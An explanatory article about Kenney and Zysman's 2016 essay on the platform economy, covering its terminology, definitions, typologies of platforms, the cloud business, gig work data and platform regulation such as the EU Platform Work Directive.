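# Kenney and Zysman's "The Rise of the Platform Economy" (2016)

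## The essay and what it means by a platform

The platform economy is economic and social activity organized through digital platforms. These are online systems, such as Amazon's marketplace or Google's app store, whose software connects groups of users and sets the terms of their dealings. Martin Kenney and John Zysman, professors at the University of California, argued for the name in *The Rise of the Platform Economy* (2016), a nine-page essay in the spring issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*, a quarterly magazine about science policy. They wrote that platforms were reorganizing markets, work and value capture (taking a share of the value that an activity creates, for instance through a fee). They thought that who gained from this would depend on public policy and corporate strategy as well as the technology.

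Zysman, a political economist, and Kenney, who taught community and regional development at UC Davis, both came to the subject from outside computer science. Zysman joined the Berkeley faculty in 1974, according to *John Zysman*, a profile by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington. In 1982 he helped found the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), which studies how countries and their firms adjust to changes in technology and trade. Kenney had written on biotechnology, venture capital and Silicon Valley, and he reports in his university *Biography* that he spent two decades as a senior project director at BRIE.

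### A question about jobs

The essay grew out of Zysman and Kenney's paper on employment, *Where Will Work Come From in the Era of the Cloud and Big Data*, dated July 6, 2015. It was one of a series of briefs on the next 25 years of the US economy that the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, released that month. The paper starts from what they call the commodity trap, in which firms around the world can now make roughly the same crane or component, so they compete on price, and wages and profit margins suffer. One way out is to sell a service along with the product. Cargotec, a Finnish maker of port equipment, faced Chinese competitors with very similar cranes and decided to sell port management as well.

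The brief deals with manufacturing and services first and discusses platforms at length only in its second half, but its introduction already lists Uber, Airbnb and YouTube and says that cloud computing is giving rise to "an entirely new category of work organization, which we term the 'platform economy.'" That definition is much narrower than the meaning the phrase later took on. The brief later refers to the "1099 or platform economy", as if the two were one thing (Form 1099 is the US tax form that reports payments to people who are not employees). Zysman and Kenney's *Working in the Cloud* (2015), a summary from July 25, already describes platforms as carrying social and political activity too, but it compares "the algorithms running in the cloud" to the factory of the Industrial Revolution. By the spring of 2016, the comparison was between the factory and the platforms themselves.

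### Why not "sharing" or "gig"

Enthusiasts described the new firms as part of a "creative economy" or "sharing economy". People who worried about workers preferred "gig economy" or "1099 economy", or wrote of a "precariat", a class of people in insecure work. Kenney and Zysman thought the choice of label mattered because a label influences how people study and regulate what it names.

Kenney and Zysman objected to the word "sharing" because hardly anyone on these platforms shares anything. An Airbnb host rents out a room and an Uber driver sells a ride, and the firms "monetize human effort and consumer assets". They cited Wikipedia and open-source software such as Linux as examples of sharing in the ordinary sense. Kenney, Zysman and Bearson were harsher in *Transformation or Structural Change?* (2021), writing that the word had been "extremely useful when talking to government officials"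 while the firms ignored rules on taxis and zoning. An Uber car does not go through the same inspections as a taxi, and the saving is an example of regulatory arbitrage, an advantage that a firm gains by operating outside rules that bind its established competitors.

The label "sharing" still has some justification. Kenney and colleagues quote a 2015 definition in which consumers grant each other access to idle goods "possibly for money", which would include Airbnb hosts. They also cite interviews in which some providers had goals beyond income. "Sharing" may therefore describe what some people on these platforms think they are doing, though not how Uber or Airbnb earns its money.

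The term "gig," by contrast, is accurate but too narrow. Gig work is work paid by the task or short job, without a continuing contract. Zysman and Kenney had already described consignment work alongside it, in which someone finishes an app, a video or a book, a platform distributes it, and the maker earns money only if people buy or view it. Neither a YouTube producer nor a software firm that sells games to Facebook's users does gig work in this sense. Facebook had 3,200 employees at the end of 2011, while one estimate that the brief cites put outsiders' work on apps for Facebook at the equivalent of 53,000 jobs. Such outsiders are complementors, people or firms whose products add value to a platform. Together with the users and the platform itself, they make up its ecosystem.

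Kenney and Zysman settled on "platform economy", which they called "a more neutral term". It is neutral at least in taking no side on whether the change is good. *Platform Capitalism* (2023), a later discussion of the literature, questions their neutrality, remarking that the two "were definitely excited" about the digital revolution. That charge is hard to reconcile with their essay, in which they ask whether platforms are producing "a cyberized Downton Abbey", with a small elite of owners above a large underclass. Their own later work gives a better reason to doubt that the term is neutral. In everyday speech a platform is a flat thing that holds people up, but Kenney and colleagues describe the relation between a platform and its ecosystem as hierarchical, with the members "at the mercy of the platform". The word therefore flatters platform owners by implying that the relation is more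 equal than it is.

### Who introduced the term

Kenney and colleagues state that they introduced "platform economy" in 2015, in a BRIE working paper. The Roosevelt brief supports that year, but they may not have been the first to use the term. In early June 2015, a month before the date on the brief, the British newspaper *The Observer* published a piece by the critic Evgeny Morozov about Uber and Amazon. Its web address, which appears in the 2021 article's list of references, contains the words "platform economy". An editor may well have chosen those words, and Kenney and colleagues cite the piece for a different phrase, "platform capitalism". But unless the working paper came out in the first months of the year, someone else had put the two words together before them. A similar phrase was also in use. The slides for *Platform Shift*, a talk from May 21 (Van Alstyne, 2015), include the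 name of a website on "platform economics", which means the study of platform businesses. Kenney and Zysman can fairly claim an early definition of "platform economy" and a sustained argument for the term.

Kenney and Zysman's term "platform economy" had a rival in "platform capitalism", which the German blogger Sascha Lobo had used in 2014 in a critique of the sharing economy and which Nick Srnicek took as a book title in 2017. According to the 2021 article, they did not adopt the rival term because the critical change was that platforms were becoming powerful organizers of enormous areas of economic activity, rather than the emergence of firms that ran websites for "sharing" or gig work, which were rather small.

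This explanation is incomplete because it gives a good reason to avoid "sharing" and "gig" but none to avoid "capitalism". Leaving out "capitalism" is odder still because the authors say their thinking in 2015 was framed by the regulationist school, which studies how capitalism settles into a stable phase, such as Fordist mass production, and how it moves on to another. Their recollection also makes the history slightly neater than it was. In 2021 the main actors are the mega-platforms, firms such as Amazon and Google that run several platforms across industries. In the July 2015 brief, the new term meant a way of organizing work, although the brief noted that the Apple and Google app stores dwarfed every other online marketplace.

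### Two definitions

Kenney and Zysman used the word "platform" in two senses. In the strict sense, which comes from computing, a platform gives a broad set of users shared techniques, technologies and interfaces, so that they "can build what they want on a stable substrate". The looser sense covers any platform on which "social and economic interactions are mediated online, often by apps". Kenney and Zysman admitted that no definition yet allowed them to specify "precisely what is in and out of the category".

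Android, Google's operating system for smartphones, meets the strict definition in two ways. App developers write programs for it through its published interfaces, and handset makers can build on it because its code is open. Apple's iOS, the essay's other example, is open only to app developers, and both systems somewhat restrict what developers may build or sell. Android also meets the loose definition, but through Google's app store, where developers and phone owners do business. A firm can easily have a marketplace like this without a system that others build on, or the system without the marketplace.

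Uber has only the second part. Kenney and Zysman wrote that, as far as they knew, Uber did "not yet" let others establish businesses on it, such as a pizza delivery fleet. They counted it as a platform anyway, because its algorithms run a digital market and might in time support an ecosystem, "albeit one it controls". That control extended even to tipping. Kenney and colleagues report that for years the Uber app had no way to leave a tip, because the chief executive thought tipping created friction. Drivers had to wait until the company changed its mind, whereas a developer can add a missing function to Android. Uber does deliver food through Uber Eats, but this is its own service and so does not meet the strict definition.

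The essay first cites Wikipedia as an example of real sharing, in contrast to Uber and Airbnb, and later as a platform whose participants manage it by "a consensus set of rules". Wikipedia clearly fits the loose definition, since its editors deal with one another online and through its software. Whether it fits the strict one is unclear. It offers a broad set of users shared tools on a stable base, but they cannot build what they want, because they all work on one encyclopedia and other editors can undo what they add. It also collects no fee and has no platform owner in the sense of a firm that takes a share of what users create.

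The loose definition is useful because, with the strict one alone, the essay would have been about operating systems and cloud services, and would have said little about the firms whose disputes with taxi companies, hotels and city governments had drawn attention to the subject. The loose definition also makes who sets the terms the central question. This lets Kenney and Zysman compare Uber, which belonged to a few entrepreneurs and their investors, with Wikipedia and a Danish agricultural cooperative owned by its participants, and ask how the benefits differ.

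The weakness of the looser wording is that nearly everything online mediates some interaction, including an airline's booking page and a newspaper's comment section. It would also make the Amazon of 1999 a platform, although Amazon began as a website that sold products and moved to a platform strategy only in 2000. The word "multisided" would have excluded the earlier Amazon. The essay uses that word on its first page, drawing on work by Michael Cusumano, Annabelle Gawer and Peter Evans, to mean that platforms bring together two or more groups, such as sellers and buyers, but the looser wording further on omits it. Zysman and Kenney (2016) restored it in *The Next Phase in the Digital Revolution*, a report from October of that year, which presents the multisided version as the conventional use of "platform" and the strict version as the computer scientist's.

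The essay uses "platform" for two rather different kinds of business. In *Assessing the Platform Economy* (2016), a set of replies in the magazine's next issue, a vice president of the Center for Global Enterprise complained that the essay dwelt on labor and neglected what outside developers contribute to innovation. The critic separated platforms that only match people for transactions from "integrated" ones that also let third parties build on them, and reported that the top US platforms had earned $1.3 trillion in profits over five years, against $86 billion for Europe's, which were few and of the matching kind. The figures do not prove that outside developers made the difference, since American firms also had a large and rich home market. Finding out whether they did requires a strict definition of "platform", because a loose one hides the contrast between the two kinds.

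The definition of the platform economy was still unsettled in 2017, when the introduction to a forum in the journal *Intereconomics*, with papers by Zysman, Kenney and Drahokoupil, listed "its very definition" among the things that remained unclear. It also listed the platform economy's size and number of workers, which are hard to measure without a definition. In *Understanding work in the online platform economy*, Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2023) distinguish a narrow, a broad and a systemic perspective on such work. The definition now has practical consequences. Shohbit S reports in *Platform Power and the Future of Work* that the International Labour Organization agreed in June 2025 to establish binding labor standards for the platform economy, and applying such standards requires deciding which firms belong to it.

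### Algorithms, data and rented computers

On either definition a platform is software at work on data, and Kenney and Zysman trace its rise to a change in services. Once a firm can write down a service task as explicit rules, a computer can carry it out, and the firm can split it up or combine it with others. Data are the raw material. Lyft, a ride service like Uber, combines maps, current road conditions and driver availability into a price estimate, then charges the card it has on file. Cloud computing lets firms rent the machines for this. One collection of servers can run many "virtual" computers, so a provider can sell each customer as much storage and processing as that customer wants at the moment. A new company used to have to buy equipment for the traffic it hoped to get. Now it pays for what it uses and adds capacity as users arrive, which turns computing from a capital expense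 into an operating expense and makes a failed experiment cost far less. Kenney and Zysman name Airbnb, Netflix, Snapchat and Uber as firms that rented from Amazon or a similar provider from the start, though they caution that a platform is much easier to build than to make successful. For the cloud providers, however, scale matters enormously, so a great many platforms rent their computers from a few very large firms, including Amazon and Google, which also run platforms of their own.

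## The five types of platform

In Issues in Science and Technology, Kenney and Zysman sorted platforms into five types, beginning with those on which other platforms run. They called the five "some of the most salient types" and listed them to give a sense of how many markets and regulations platforms affected. They added that there was "no real theory" yet of what platforms did to the economy as a whole.

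Kenney and Zysman used the term "platforms for platforms" for systems that others build on. iOS and Android are in this category because developers have built enormous ecosystems of apps on them. The cloud services Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform are also in it. In a sense, they wrote, the internet itself is the foundational platform and Google is its cataloger.

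Other platforms supply digital tools online. GitHub, which was becoming the main repository for open-source programs, made the building blocks of software much cheaper. Zenefits offered the kind of human resources software that firms such as Oracle and ADP used to sell or lease.

Platforms mediating work include LinkedIn, which competes with headhunters by selling companies access to information its members provide for free. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, companies pay people to do small tasks that need human judgment, such as labeling images. Kenney and Zysman called this a modern form of the pre-factory putting-out system, in which merchants sent materials to people who worked at home. Upwork is a worldwide exchange for freelance labor. Kenney and Zysman left open whether such platforms would increase the number of contract workers or only change how workers and customers find each other.

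The essay covers retail platforms, the most familiar type, in a single sentence that names Amazon, eBay and Etsy. Airbnb and Lyft are the "classic examples" of service-providing platforms, but this type also includes many financial firms. Kickstarter raises money for projects, Zopa arranges loans between individuals and TransferWise sends money abroad.

### How a supplier of tools could gain power

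Zenefits gets more space than any other firm on the list because Kenney and Zysman used it to explain how a supplier of tools could become powerful. Zenefits gave small businesses free software and earned commissions from insurers that wanted to sell those businesses employee benefits, which cut out local insurance brokers. If Zenefits became the dominant supplier, it would hold data on many small businesses and could use that data to design further services. Its customers would depend on the software for their daily administration and would find it hard to leave. Zenefits could then change the terms of its service by changing its code.

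This all depends on Zenefits becoming dominant, and Kenney and Zysman gave no evidence that it was about to. Its immediate trouble in 2016 was with the state insurance commissions, whose regulatory role it acknowledged it had threatened. *The Platform Economy Matures* (Kenney, Bearson and Zysman, 2021) gives a better example of the mechanism in Amazon, which can see which products sell well for the outside merchants on its marketplace and then bring out its own competing brand. Amazon can also raise the merchants' fees, and they have no close substitute to move to. The danger Kenney and Zysman saw in Zenefits is therefore real, but it comes from data and lock-in and has little to do with supplying tools.

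### Firms that fit several types, or none

Amazon appears under three of the five headings. AWS is a platform for platforms, Mechanical Turk mediates work, and the marketplace is retail. This overlap is not a serious problem if one is classifying platforms rather than firms.

Lyft is harder to classify because it fits two types. Kenney and Zysman list it as a service provider, and passengers do buy a service, but they pay largely for a driver's work. Elsewhere in the essay, Kenney and Zysman use Uber's drivers, who do the same job, as a leading example of contract work on platforms. They do not separate the two types by customer, although Mechanical Turk and LinkedIn sell mainly to companies while Lyft and Airbnb sell mainly to individuals. Doing so would put a cleaner who finds clients through an app in a different type from a copy editor on Upwork.

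The choice affects how large platform work appears to be. Evans and Gawer (2016), in *The Rise of the Platform Enterprise*, surveyed platform companies worth at least $1 billion and found workplace platforms largely absent. They suggested that the business was too fragmented, by type of work and by place, for any one firm to grow so large. But their survey lists Uber and LinkedIn under other headings, and counting them as mediators of work would lead to the opposite conclusion.

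Facebook and YouTube do not fit clearly into any of the five types. Kenney and Zysman write that Facebook provides an infrastructure for other platforms as well as social media, so its tools for app developers might count as a platform for platforms. But people mostly use Facebook to see what others post, which does not involve buying work, goods or services from one another. The essay compares YouTube and Instagram to galleries that sell artists' work on consignment, but consignment is not one of the five types.

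The list has no type for advertising. In the first quarter of 2016, advertisers supplied 96.6 percent of Facebook's revenue and 89 percent of Google's, according to Nick Srnicek's 2017 book *Platform Capitalism*. Kenney and Zysman noted that some platform owners "tax" transactions while others sell advertising, but they did not use this difference to sort platforms.

Most of these difficulties arise because the list mixes two principles. "Platforms for platforms" and suppliers of tools are defined by technical function, meaning what they give to the people who build on them or work with them, while the work, retail and service types are defined by what people trade. A platform can have both a technical function and a trade, so it can easily fit two types. Zenefits also fits two, because it supplied tools but made its money as a marketplace for insurance. The overlap does little harm in a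 list meant only to show how far platforms reach. It would matter a good deal to anyone counting platforms by type or writing a law for one type, because some firms would fit two types and others none.

### Two other schemes from the same period

In a survey published in January 2016, shortly before the essay, Evans and Gawer sorted platforms by what they do for their users. A transaction platform helps people or organizations trade when they would otherwise have difficulty finding each other. An innovation platform is a base on which other firms develop products, and an integrated platform is both. Investment platforms, such as SoftBank in Japan and Naspers in South Africa, hold stakes in many platform businesses. Evans and Gawer conceded that these are arguably not platforms "per se", and the category does seem to describe platform owners.

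This scheme is more consistent than Kenney and Zysman's, but 160 of the 176 companies in the survey were transaction platforms. Five were innovation platforms, six were integrated and five were investment platforms. A regulator can learn little about Uber, eBay or LinkedIn from a category that includes all three. The scheme is more useful for comparing value. The six integrated companies (Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Alibaba and Xiaomi) were worth $2 trillion, nearly half of the total, while the 160 transaction platforms were worth $1.1 trillion. Combining a marketplace with a base for outside developers is evidently associated with great size, although a survey at one date cannot show which came first.

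In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek distinguished five types of platform by how a firm makes money and what it owns. Advertising platforms, such as Google and Facebook, collect data on their users and use it to sell advertising space. Cloud platforms, such as AWS and Salesforce, rent out hardware and software. Industrial platforms, such as those GE and Siemens were building, connect factory machines to the internet. Product platforms turn a good into a service, as Spotify does with music and Rolls-Royce does with jet engines, which airlines pay for by the hour. Lean platforms, such as Uber and Airbnb, own as little as possible and leave the cars, the homes and their upkeep to other people.

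Srnicek's scheme covers Facebook, and also manufacturing, which none of Kenney and Zysman's five types includes. Its weak point is the product platform, which doesn't seem to fit Srnicek's definition of platforms as intermediaries between different groups of users. Rolls-Royce, for example, supplies engines and maintenance to airlines, and it is hard to see who the other group would be.

The table shows where Amazon and Uber fall in each scheme. Uber is missing from Kenney and Zysman's list, so the table places it where they put Lyft.

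| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Amazon | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenney and Zysman | Technical function, or what people trade | Platform for platforms, work and retail | Services, arguably also work |
| Evans and Gawer | What the platform does for its users | Integrated | Transaction |
| Srnicek | Source of revenue and ownership of assets | Nearly all five types | Lean |

Only Evans and Gawer give Amazon a single label, though they name Amazon Marketplace separately as a transaction platform. It also isn't obvious which of Amazon's businesses should determine its label. Most people knew Amazon for retail, but Srnicek reports that AWS made more profit than the core retail service in the first quarter of 2016.

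Uber seems easier to classify, though its category could change. Srnicek points out that Uber hoped to run a fleet of self-driving cars, which would turn it from a lean platform into a product platform. On Kenney and Zysman's list, Uber would then still provide services but no longer mediate drivers' work. It might not even count as a platform under Evans and Gawer's definition, because it would carry passengers in its own cars instead of bringing two groups together.

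### The authors' later distinctions

Kenney and Zysman, writing with Bearson, drew two simpler distinctions in *The Platform Economy Matures*. The first is between exchange platforms and product platforms. An exchange platform is an online place for transactions and other exchanges of goods, information and opinion. A product platform has a fixed core, such as an industry standard, from which complementors create something of their own. Srnicek uses "product platform" differently, for platforms that rent out goods. The distinction is close to Evans and Gawer's between transaction and innovation platforms, and to the essay's between loose and strict definitions.

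This classification settles some of the hard cases. Facebook is an exchange platform because people exchange information and opinions there, even when no money changes hands. Lyft is also an exchange platform, whether a trip is seen as a service or as work. Apple's iOS is a product platform with an exchange platform, the app store, attached to it. The drawback is that nearly all of the work, retail and service platforms now fall into one very large category, much as they do in Evans and Gawer's classification.

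The other distinction is between mega-platform firms and sectoral firms, which operate in one industry and usually have one platform. Amazon is a mega-platform firm. The 2021 paper describes it as "a constellation of services and platforms" and follows its growth in eight directions, including its own product sales, the marketplace, logistics, cloud services and entertainment. Some of these are not platforms. Amazon is an ordinary retailer when it sells from its own stock, and the paper treats its warehouses as conventional warehousing. The 2016 paper classed Mechanical Turk as a platform mediating work, but the 2021 paper discusses it with cloud services because Amazon developed both for internal use before opening them to outsiders.

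The difference between the two kinds of firm is one of degree, as Uber shows. Kenney and Zysman group it with platforms that largely stay within one industry, but also describe its expansion from limousines into food delivery, electric bicycles and transport for health care providers. Airbnb has expanded similarly.

### Cloud providers as a separate business

The "platforms for platforms" type has changed the most since 2016. In *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (*Politics & Society*, 2025), Tan and Thelen argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have developed a cloud business model that differs from the platform model it grew out of. In the older model, for which they cite Kenney and Zysman among others, a firm owns few physical assets, attracts millions of consumers and uses their data to strengthen its hold on a market.

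Cloud providers, by contrast, own a great deal. The three firms invested over $200 billion in 2024 to upgrade their data centers and open new ones. They sell mainly to large companies and compete more on computing power than on data. They also depend more on their partners. Microsoft provided the computing capacity that OpenAI needed to train the models behind ChatGPT, and relied on those models because its own were less capable.

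AI has made the business even more capital-intensive, since training a large language model can take a data center full of expensive chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that the same three firms projected $495 billion of capital spending for 2026, 61 percent more than in 2025. Much of that was for AI data centers and similar infrastructure.

The contrast with the older model is overstated in places. Amazon was never asset-light, and Evans and Gawer noted its large warehouses in 2016. Some firms that don't rent out their computers also spend heavily. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) adds Meta, Facebook's owner, to the same three companies, and Tan and Thelen do not list Meta among the cloud providers. They also acknowledge that older services still bring in most of Amazon's and Google's revenue.

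Tan and Thelen disagree more deeply with Srnicek, who had made cloud platforms a separate type years earlier but thought that they too were a means of collecting data. A firm that sells software loses contact with it, whereas a firm that rents it out can keep collecting data for as long as the customer uses it. Tan and Thelen reply that cloud providers do not gain from data the way Facebook does, because their customers pay them for computing. The spending figures support Tan and Thelen's view of what the providers compete over, but they do not show that the data are worthless.

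Even with these reservations, AWS no longer belongs in the same type as iOS and Android. Apple and Google have power over app developers because they control access to phone owners, and a developer who wants to reach iPhone users has to deal with Apple. A cloud provider has to spend enormous sums before it earns anything, and AWS took nine years to make a profit. Cloud customers can also split their business among providers. In a survey that Tan and Thelen cite, 81 percent of firms used more than one, although moving an established system between providers can still be difficult.

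The name "platforms for platforms" has also become too narrow for cloud providers, because many of their customers are not platforms. Toyota uses AWS to predict when factory equipment will fail, and Citibank is moving much of its computing to Google Cloud. When part of AWS failed in December 2021, the outage interrupted Netflix and Disney+, disrupted two airlines, and stopped a brand of robot vacuum cleaner from working.

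## How platforms are said to change markets, value and work

Kenney and Zysman's argument in Issues in Science and Technology can be summarized as five claims: platforms become the place where people trade, their owners take part of the value that users create, work moves out of regular employment, a few owners gain power over everyone who depends on them, and political and business choices decide who benefits. Kenney and Zysman stressed the last claim most, since there would be little point in debating policy if technology alone determined the outcome.

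### Platforms become the place where trade happens

A shop that joins an online marketplace still chooses its stock, but the owner of the marketplace decides how customers find the shop, how they pay and how they complain. Kenney and Zysman thought that platforms often gained this control through regulatory arbitrage. They wrote that founders increasingly believed a firm that moved first could change the law by making its own practices normal.

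Uber and Airbnb are the usual examples, but Amazon did something similar. According to *The Platform Economy Matures*, Amazon did not at first charge state and local sales tax, which offset part of the cost of delivery, and it served high-tax California from warehouses in Nevada. This helped Amazon get started but cannot explain its position today, because it now collects the tax and has warehouses around every major US city.

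In the same paper, Kenney, Bearson and Zysman tried to measure how far platforms had spread. They checked whether a platform with a reasonable market presence came between buyers and sellers in each of 451 US service industries, using the narrowest categories of the official classification. They called the effect direct if the sale took place on the platform, as on Amazon, and indirect if the platform only led the buyer to the seller, as Yelp does with its restaurant reviews. By this test, platforms directly affected 34 percent of the industries, indirectly affected 36 percent and had no identifiable effect on 30 percent. The affected industries contain over 5.2 million business locations.

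These figures measure the presence of platforms in an industry, not their share of its trade. Once a platform is active in an industry, every business in that industry counts as affected. Ambulance services count as directly affected because of Uber, although one study found that its arrival in a city reduced ambulance use by only 7 percent. General warehousing counts because of Flowspace, a booking service with just over 1,000 warehouses in an industry that has more than 12,000. Yelp affects 11 percent of industries and Amazon only 9 percent, although Amazon is a much larger business.

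Online shares of trade can vary widely. Amazon had about 24 percent of US online grocery sales, but before the pandemic less than a tenth of grocery shopping took place online, so Amazon's online sales were under 2.4 percent of all US grocery sales. *Platforms and industrial change* puts the online share of Chinese retail sales at 33 percent in 2018, though this includes sales that shops make on their own websites.

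The study may also miss some effects because it leaves out manufacturing and counts some doubtful cases as unaffected. It is good evidence that platforms are present in most US service industries, but it can't show that they have become the main place of trade in most of them.

### Users create value and owners capture part of it

Kenney and Zysman argued that every platform depends on people who contribute something to it, such as searches, professional contacts or the use of a car. The owner can then take a share through a fee or advertising.

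Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride and the platform keeps 25 percent. (This figure is only illustrative, since Uber's share varies from trip to trip.) The driver receives $15 and, after $6 for fuel, insurance and wear on the car, earns $9 for the work. The platform gets $5 toward its own costs and profit without having bought a car. Raising its fee to 30 percent would take another dollar from the driver, reducing those earnings by about 11 percent.

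When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, it took a 30 percent commission, so a developer who sold a $10 app received $7 and Apple kept $3. Each further copy costs the developer almost nothing, but the developer has already paid to make the app. If that cost $70,000, the developer has to sell 10,000 copies to recover it, compared with 7,000 if there were no commission. A developer may sell hardly any copies, whereas a driver who works a shift will almost certainly take in some money.

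Advertising hides the charge, because users pay nothing and businesses pay to reach them. A platform that starts with advertising can also add a fee later. Kenney, Bearson and Zysman cite a 2019 report that Yelp was putting its own phone numbers on restaurants' pages so it could charge the restaurants a "referral fee" of 15 to 20 percent.

A platform owner can charge a fee without taking out more than it puts in. Uber finds the passenger and handles the payment, and without the app a driver might spend much of the day looking for customers. Judging whether the split is fair would require comparing what drivers or developers earn with what they could earn without the platform, and the 2016 essay does not make that comparison. Owners have done well, although their share prices often rise before their profits do. In December 2020, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Facebook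 made up 22 percent of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. But much of that value comes from ordinary products such as Apple's phones and Microsoft's office software.

### Work moves from employment to gigs and consignment

Platform firms directly employ few people, and most of them are well paid. In 2016 Uber had about 1,500 employees. Kenney and Zysman used Gina Neff's term "venture laborers" for these staff, who earn high wages and can become rich if the firm's value rises, but have to look for another job if it fails. Other scholars had left such employees out of their classifications of platform labor because they are a small and very privileged part of the workforce, but Kenney and colleagues later included them in theirs.

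Most of the people who create value for a platform are outside the firm. Kenney and Zysman compared gig work with the putting-out system, under which people once made shoes, clothing or firearms at home instead of on the firm's premises. Kenney and colleagues point out that early industrialists moved production into factories because putting-out gave them too little control over it. A platform keeps control of work done outside the firm through its software and terms of use. Drivers also supply their own cars, whereas the merchants of the putting-out system supplied the materials.

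Kenney and Zysman wrote that returns from consignment work follow a power law, so a few makers of apps, videos and books earn a great deal, while a very long tail of others produce most of the content for no money. Someone who works on consignment may therefore earn nothing for a year's work, whereas the risk for a gig worker is low hourly pay.

Kenney and Zysman left open whether platforms add to contract work. US tax records suggest that the main change has been in how contract workers find customers, with some growth in their number. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023*, used Form 1099 records and found that gig work had grown by a little over half a percentage point of the workforce by 2023. Platform work expanded rapidly, while other freelancing declined. A 2025 draft by Garin and colleagues puts the number of platform workers at about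 5.8 million in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2019. These totals don't show whether the same people moved from one kind of work to the other. Oddly, the number of people who declared self-employment income and had a matching form also stayed constant over the period.

Most of these workers probably have another source of income. *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market*, which uses earlier tax data, reports that platform driving was typically a second source of earnings. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) found that, apart from such driving, the share of people whose primary job was gig work had changed little. In a national survey, *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work as their primary job in the past week, and 4.4 percent had done some in the past six months. Much larger numbers usually come from wider definitions. The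 Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there*, for example, counts at least 42 million Americans but includes gig work of every kind.

The usual figure for the European Union is 43 million platform workers, which Haász (2026) attributes to the European Commission in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. This figure is poor evidence of growth because the Commission published the same number in 2021 as a forecast for 2025. The evidence on pay is more specific. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

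Kenney and Zysman also doubted that automation would lead to a "workerless society" and expected that more people would be only loosely tied to an employer. That still looks right overall. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

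### A few owners gain power over everyone who depends on them

A ride service with many drivers attracts passengers, and the passengers attract more drivers, so the largest service tends to keep growing at the expense of the others. Kenney and Zysman wrote that many platform markets are therefore winner-take-all, with only one or two companies surviving. The survivors can then squeeze drivers, merchants and customers, though Kenney and Zysman allowed that competition between similar platforms, such as Uber and Lyft, might reduce this power.

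*The Platform Economy Matures* describes two ways platform owners exercise their power. The owner can change the software, which determines what users can do. It can also change the contract, because the terms everyone has to accept normally let the owner rewrite them at any time. Amazon had about two million active sellers when the paper came out, and none of them could negotiate those terms as a supplier negotiates with a shop.

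Amazon's market shares show that "winner-take-all" is too strong. The paper cites estimates from 2019 that give Amazon 27 percent of online sales in Germany, 30 percent in the United Kingdom and about 20 percent in Japan, where Rakuten had the same share. Amazon failed in China. Kenney, Bearson and Zysman now write of "winner-take-most" markets. But a firm can have power over the people who sell through it without being a monopoly, since few merchants can afford to lose 30 percent of their potential customers. How easily a user can leave seems to matter more than the platform's exact share. Large AWS customers can turn to other cloud providers, so they are in a much better position than a small merchant on Amazon's marketplace.

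In a letter to Issues in Science and Technology, a critic at the Center for Global Enterprise wrote that Kenney and Zysman dwelt too much on labor and called their view "very US-centric". The critic argued that platforms had only "a marginal impact on employment relations" but were "golden geese" for innovation, because the large American firms were investing a good part of their profits in artificial intelligence and automation.

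The criticism that the paper is US-centric is fair when applied to its choice of companies. Kenney and Zysman discussed German industrial policy and the Nordic welfare states but named no Asian platforms, even though these had, by the critic's count, earned $217 billion in five years, two and a half times as much as European ones. The argument about innovation is weaker, because profits are a poor measure of innovation and a company can invent new things while squeezing the people who depend on it.

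By 2021 the authors had moved closer to their critic on employment, since they treated gig firms as a side issue. But Kenney and colleagues were worried about the power of the mega-platforms over other businesses, and how quickly these firms could enter a new market. Google, for instance, introduced its Drive storage service to compete with Dropbox and soon combined it with its own document software. They argued that such a contest can be over before governments have considered any rules.

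### Choices, not technology, decide the outcome

Kenney and Zysman took the phrase "code is law" from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. It means that software restricts what people can do, much as a law does, and is often harder to disobey. Their example was the 2016 dispute between Apple and the US Justice Department over access to a locked iPhone. A judge could issue a warrant, but it would have no effect unless someone changed the phone's code.

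This is consistent with the premise. A government may find that the software has already settled the matter, but a company chose to write the software that way, and a court can force the company to change it. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled against the system that the delivery firm Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts. The court found it unlawful that the system penalized riders who had missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike.

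Kenney and Zysman found the Danish model of "flexible security" the most promising social policy. Employers can cut or change their workforce fairly freely, while people who lose their jobs get income support, training and help finding new work. Many benefits come with citizenship, whereas in the United States pensions and health insurance had long depended on having an employer. Under the Danish system, someone could in principle move between a job, gig work and their own business without losing protection each time, and might be more willing to take a risk. Kenney and Zysman did not think the model would solve every problem. One difficulty is funding, since platforms that treat workers as self-employed can avoid contributing. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that poor protection for platform workers costs EU governments up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social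 insurance contributions.

Current rules on platform work are a good test of the premise, because the same companies use similar software in many countries. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a person who works through an app counts as an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also requires companies to tell workers how automated systems judge them, and allows only humans to suspend or dismiss workers. In a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had shut them out of a platform at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing.

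EU member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Haász reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Denmark, had not published a draft by the eve of the deadline. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labor laws.

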